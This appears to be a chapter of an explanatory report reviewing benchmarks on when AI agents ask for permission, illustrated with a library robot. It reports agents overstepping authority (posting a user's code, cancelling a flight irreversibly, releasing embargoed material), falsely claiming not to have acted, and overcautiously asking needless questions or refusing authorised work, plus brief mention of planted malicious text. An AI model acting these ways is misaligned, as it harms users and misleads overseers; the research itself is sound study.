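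In a better question, the agent names the action and what it affects, mentions anything it cannot undo, and says what will happen if nobody answers. For example, the robot could ask the librarian on duty, "May I throw away the loose notes on desk 12? I can't get them back afterwards, so I'll leave them there unless you say yes." If it also needs to know which desk she means, it should ask that separately.

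Models respect refusals more reliably than they act on approvals. The user said no in 268 of Pochampally's tests, and no model took the denied action. But in a small test on sending messages, a GPT-OSS model took the approved action in only six of 15 attempts, and a Claude model in ten. In the other attempts, they asked again. A robot that asks twice doubles the burden on staff, who may stop reading its questions.

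### How well models judge when to ask

Pochampally's main test has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. Ten models judged every scenario five times, and three computer-science students labelled each scenario with one of the four responses. Most of the scenarios form 48 matched pairs. The two scenarios in each pair differ in a single feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo the action, or who will see the result. In one pair, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files. The agent proposes to move a thumbnail image to the Trash in one version and to delete it permanently in the other.

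The models agreed with the students' majority on 51% to 73% of scenarios. To show that such a score proves little, Pochampally wrote a crude rule after seeing the scenarios. Under this rule, an agent asks for a fact if the text contains one of 15 phrases, asks for permission if one of 14 risky words appears outside the instruction, and otherwise acts. The rule agreed with the students 69% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. The models became less willing to act, as the design intended, in 22 to 34 pairs.

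The keyword rule shows that an agent can score well without considering what is at stake. This doesn't mean an agent should react to every difference. The students' votes moved in the intended direction in only 20 pairs, fewer than for any of the models. This may be partly because five trials can register smaller changes than three votes can.

The students and the models differed most over actions that nobody had requested. In one scenario, the user asks only for a review of tomorrow's calendar, and the agent proposes to move a meeting. When the instruction no longer requested the action, the models' rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. The students' votes for acting fell from 81% to 53%, and a majority still favoured acting in eight of the 12 scenarios.

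The students also disagreed with each other. They were unanimous on 79 scenarios and had no majority on seven. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.44 on the four responses and 0.54 on the simpler question of whether to act. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with one student on 53% of scenarios and with another on 78%, so a model's score depends heavily on which student's judgment counts as correct. The ranking of the models was more stable.

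Of the 24 matched pairs about stakes or reversibility, 13 are also flawed because something else changed, such as whether the task could succeed. Without those pairs, the effect of higher stakes on GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of acting shrinks from 42 points to 12, while the effect on Claude Opus 4.8's grows from 65 points to 100. The 11 remaining pairs are too few to establish how much stakes or reversibility affects whether any model acts.

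Wording can matter as much as the scenario. Pochampally put 48 of the scenarios to each model in five equivalent ways, including a menu of responses, the same menu in a different order, and an open question. How often a model chose to act varied by up to 4 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and up to 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B. Anyone testing a robot's model should therefore try several wordings before trusting a score.

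### What changes when the agent has to act

A model that says it would ask may not do so when it carries out the task. Pochampally gave the models the same 48 scenarios as tasks, with 15 simulated tools and the option of asking the user a question. All ten models asked for permission less often than when they had judged a proposed action. The table shows five of them, and all figures are percentages. The last two columns cover 29 of the scenarios.

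| Model | Asked for permission when judging | Asked for permission when acting | Chose to act when judging | Took the proposed kind of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5 | 4.2 | 45.5 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0 | 6.7 | 61.4 | 78.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5 | 20.0 | 64.1 | 60.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3 | 16.3 | 68.3 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2 | 15.8 | 72.4 | 64.8 |

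When a model asks less, it does not always take more unauthorised actions. The two Gemini models asked much less and acted much more. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol asked less but also acted slightly less, so they must have ended more of their attempts in some other way, such as by explaining or requesting a fact.

The experiment doesn't show why the models asked less. When judging, a model sees the proposed action and a prompt about whether the user has authorised it. When acting, it has to come up with the action, and nothing in the prompt mentions permission. The mention of permission may make the models cautious, but Pochampally changed several things at once.

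Zhang and colleagues directly measured how often agents overstep. They developed 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions into 286 tasks called AuthorizationBench. Each task lists actions the user did not authorise but the software does not block. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum, but does not authorise it to post there. The agent finds the right fix but also publishes the user's code in a reply.

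Four models each attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. The agents took a listed action in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. Increasing the reasoning effort barely changed the rate. In matched tasks, agents overstepped 23.5% of the time under ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or a slow approved procedure, and 17.6% of the time when somebody had planted malicious text for them to read.

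Agents consulted the user before finishing in 32% of runs. They overstepped their authority in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the others, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject. But the agents decided when to ask. The comparison could overstate the benefit of asking if they asked mainly when the limits of their authority were obvious, since they might have respected those limits anyway, and it would understate the benefit if they asked mainly in the hardest cases.

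The simulated user also made asking unusually effective, because it was a language model with a script that described the user's true intention and listed the actions to refuse. A real librarian may be away from her desk, misunderstand the question, or approve a request without reading it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that only studies with real people could show whether asking prevents unauthorised actions.

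An agent can also ask too late. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair and stop on the other, which contains a single problem, such as a missing detail, conflicting instructions or a broken tool. Refusing and asking both count as stopping, so the results don't show which the agent should have chosen.

Across 17 models, agents correctly handled 81% of the tasks they should complete and 59% of those where they should stop. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. These results predate GPT-6-Astra. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro got both tasks right in only 69% of the pairs about a missing detail, whereas the models in Pochampally's 600 trials had a perfect record. The studies used different models and tasks, but the contrast suggests that choosing "ask for a fact" from a menu is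 easier than stopping in the middle of a job.

In one of these tasks, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Asking the user what to do was little help by then, because the original reservation was gone. This is another reason for an agent to check the whole task before taking an irreversible step. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have stopped, agents took the action or delivered the result and then claimed they hadn't, so a user who believed them could fail to repair the damage.

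When a problem appeared only during the task, 74% of failures came after a tool had shown the agent the problem. GPT-5.4 repeated a label reading "Confidential – Embargoed" and then produced the protected material. The model had seen the label, but it may not have worked out that the label applied to its task.

### Unnecessary questions

Li and colleagues tested the opposite error with 4,320 puzzles about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching pairs. The model could act, ask about a preference, ask about the group's objective, or propose relaxing a requirement. Acting was right in exactly half of the puzzles. Nearly all of GPT-6-Astra's errors were in that half, as were 468 of Claude Sonnet 5's 551 errors.

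More detailed instructions reduced the errors. On 1,080 pairs of puzzles, GPT-6-Astra made both decisions correctly in 86% of pairs with the original prompt and 89% when the prompt specified exactly what each kind of answer must contain. Also requiring supporting evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference, raised this to 95%. With the same changes, Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 74% to 82% and then 89%. A reminder about when to intervene added little once the prompt specified the required content.

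Before asking a question, the library robot could likewise write down what it would do after each possible answer, to check that the answer matters.

### Whether the studies disagree

The studies appear to conflict over whether agents ask too much or too little, but they measure different errors.

| Study | What the model does | Acting when it should not | Holding back when it should act |
|---|---|---|---|
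| Pochampally, ten models | Judges a proposed action | 20–59% of scenarios where the students would hold back | 19–29% of scenarios where they would act |
| Zhang and colleagues, 24 configurations | Works with tools | 10.5–26.6% of runs | Not measured |
| Liu and colleagues, average of 17 models | Works with tools | 41% of tasks where it should stop, including silent halts | 19% of tasks it should complete, including other failures |
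| Li and colleagues, GPT-6-Astra | Solves a puzzle in text | At most 0.8% of puzzles that need a question or a change | 14% of puzzles where it could act |

Zhang and colleagues do not count unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked about everything would do well on their main measure. In the puzzles, by contrast, permission is never in doubt, and the model only has to work out whether a missing preference or objective matters. The same agent could therefore ask about preferences it doesn't need to know and fail to ask for permission it needs. Pochampally's test counts both errors, and every model tested made both.

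Agents most often ask too little when they are working with tools, nothing reminds them about permission, and the instruction is vague or the approved route is slow. They most often ask too much when the task draws attention to missing information or when a permitted action sounds dangerous. Pochampally's summary of other research mostly fits this pattern. In two studies, coding agents often did more than an incomplete instruction allowed. In a third, models judging a proposed action held up authorised work far more often than they approved unsafe work. In a fourth, models were good at blocking unauthorised actions but often refused authorised ones that looked risky.

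This explanation is provisional, because no study has varied all these conditions on the same tasks. A good test would be to run the apartment puzzles with tools and with some actions that need permission.

The studies disagree about what counts as permission. In Zhang and colleagues' opening example, a user asks an agent to suggest emails to delete, and the agent deletes some. Zhang and colleagues count this as a violation, even though the emails are only promotions. Pochampally's students mostly accepted comparable steps beyond the request. An agent cannot satisfy both standards, and the stricter one is the better default because a user who finds the agent's questions annoying can give it wider permission in a sentence, while a user who wanted only suggestions may not notice the deletions until it is too late to reverse them.

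### Rules about when to ask

Models do much better when someone writes down what needs permission. Pochampally gave three models written policies, such as one that lets an agent reschedule a meeting if everyone attending is an employee, unless the meeting is in a protected time slot. The models had an average accuracy of between 97.3% and 100% across cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. In all six errors, a model asked when it should have acted. The same models made no errors on 17 decisions adapted from τ-bench's shop tasks.

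These tests were easy in important ways. Each policy in the main test had at most two conditions, and the model received every fact it needed to check them. Shang and colleagues' agent, described in an earlier section, sometimes broke its written policy when given requests designed to make it do so. Pochampally's results show that the models can follow a clear rule about asking, but not that they will keep following it when a customer persists or in the middle of a long task.

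Still, writing such rules takes little effort and removes much of the doubt that the models handle badly. The library could tell its robot to ask the librarian on duty before it discards anything a reader has left behind, and to move books between open shelves without asking. A rule that requires asking should name the person who can give permission, because a robot told only to ask might accept an answer from whoever is nearest.
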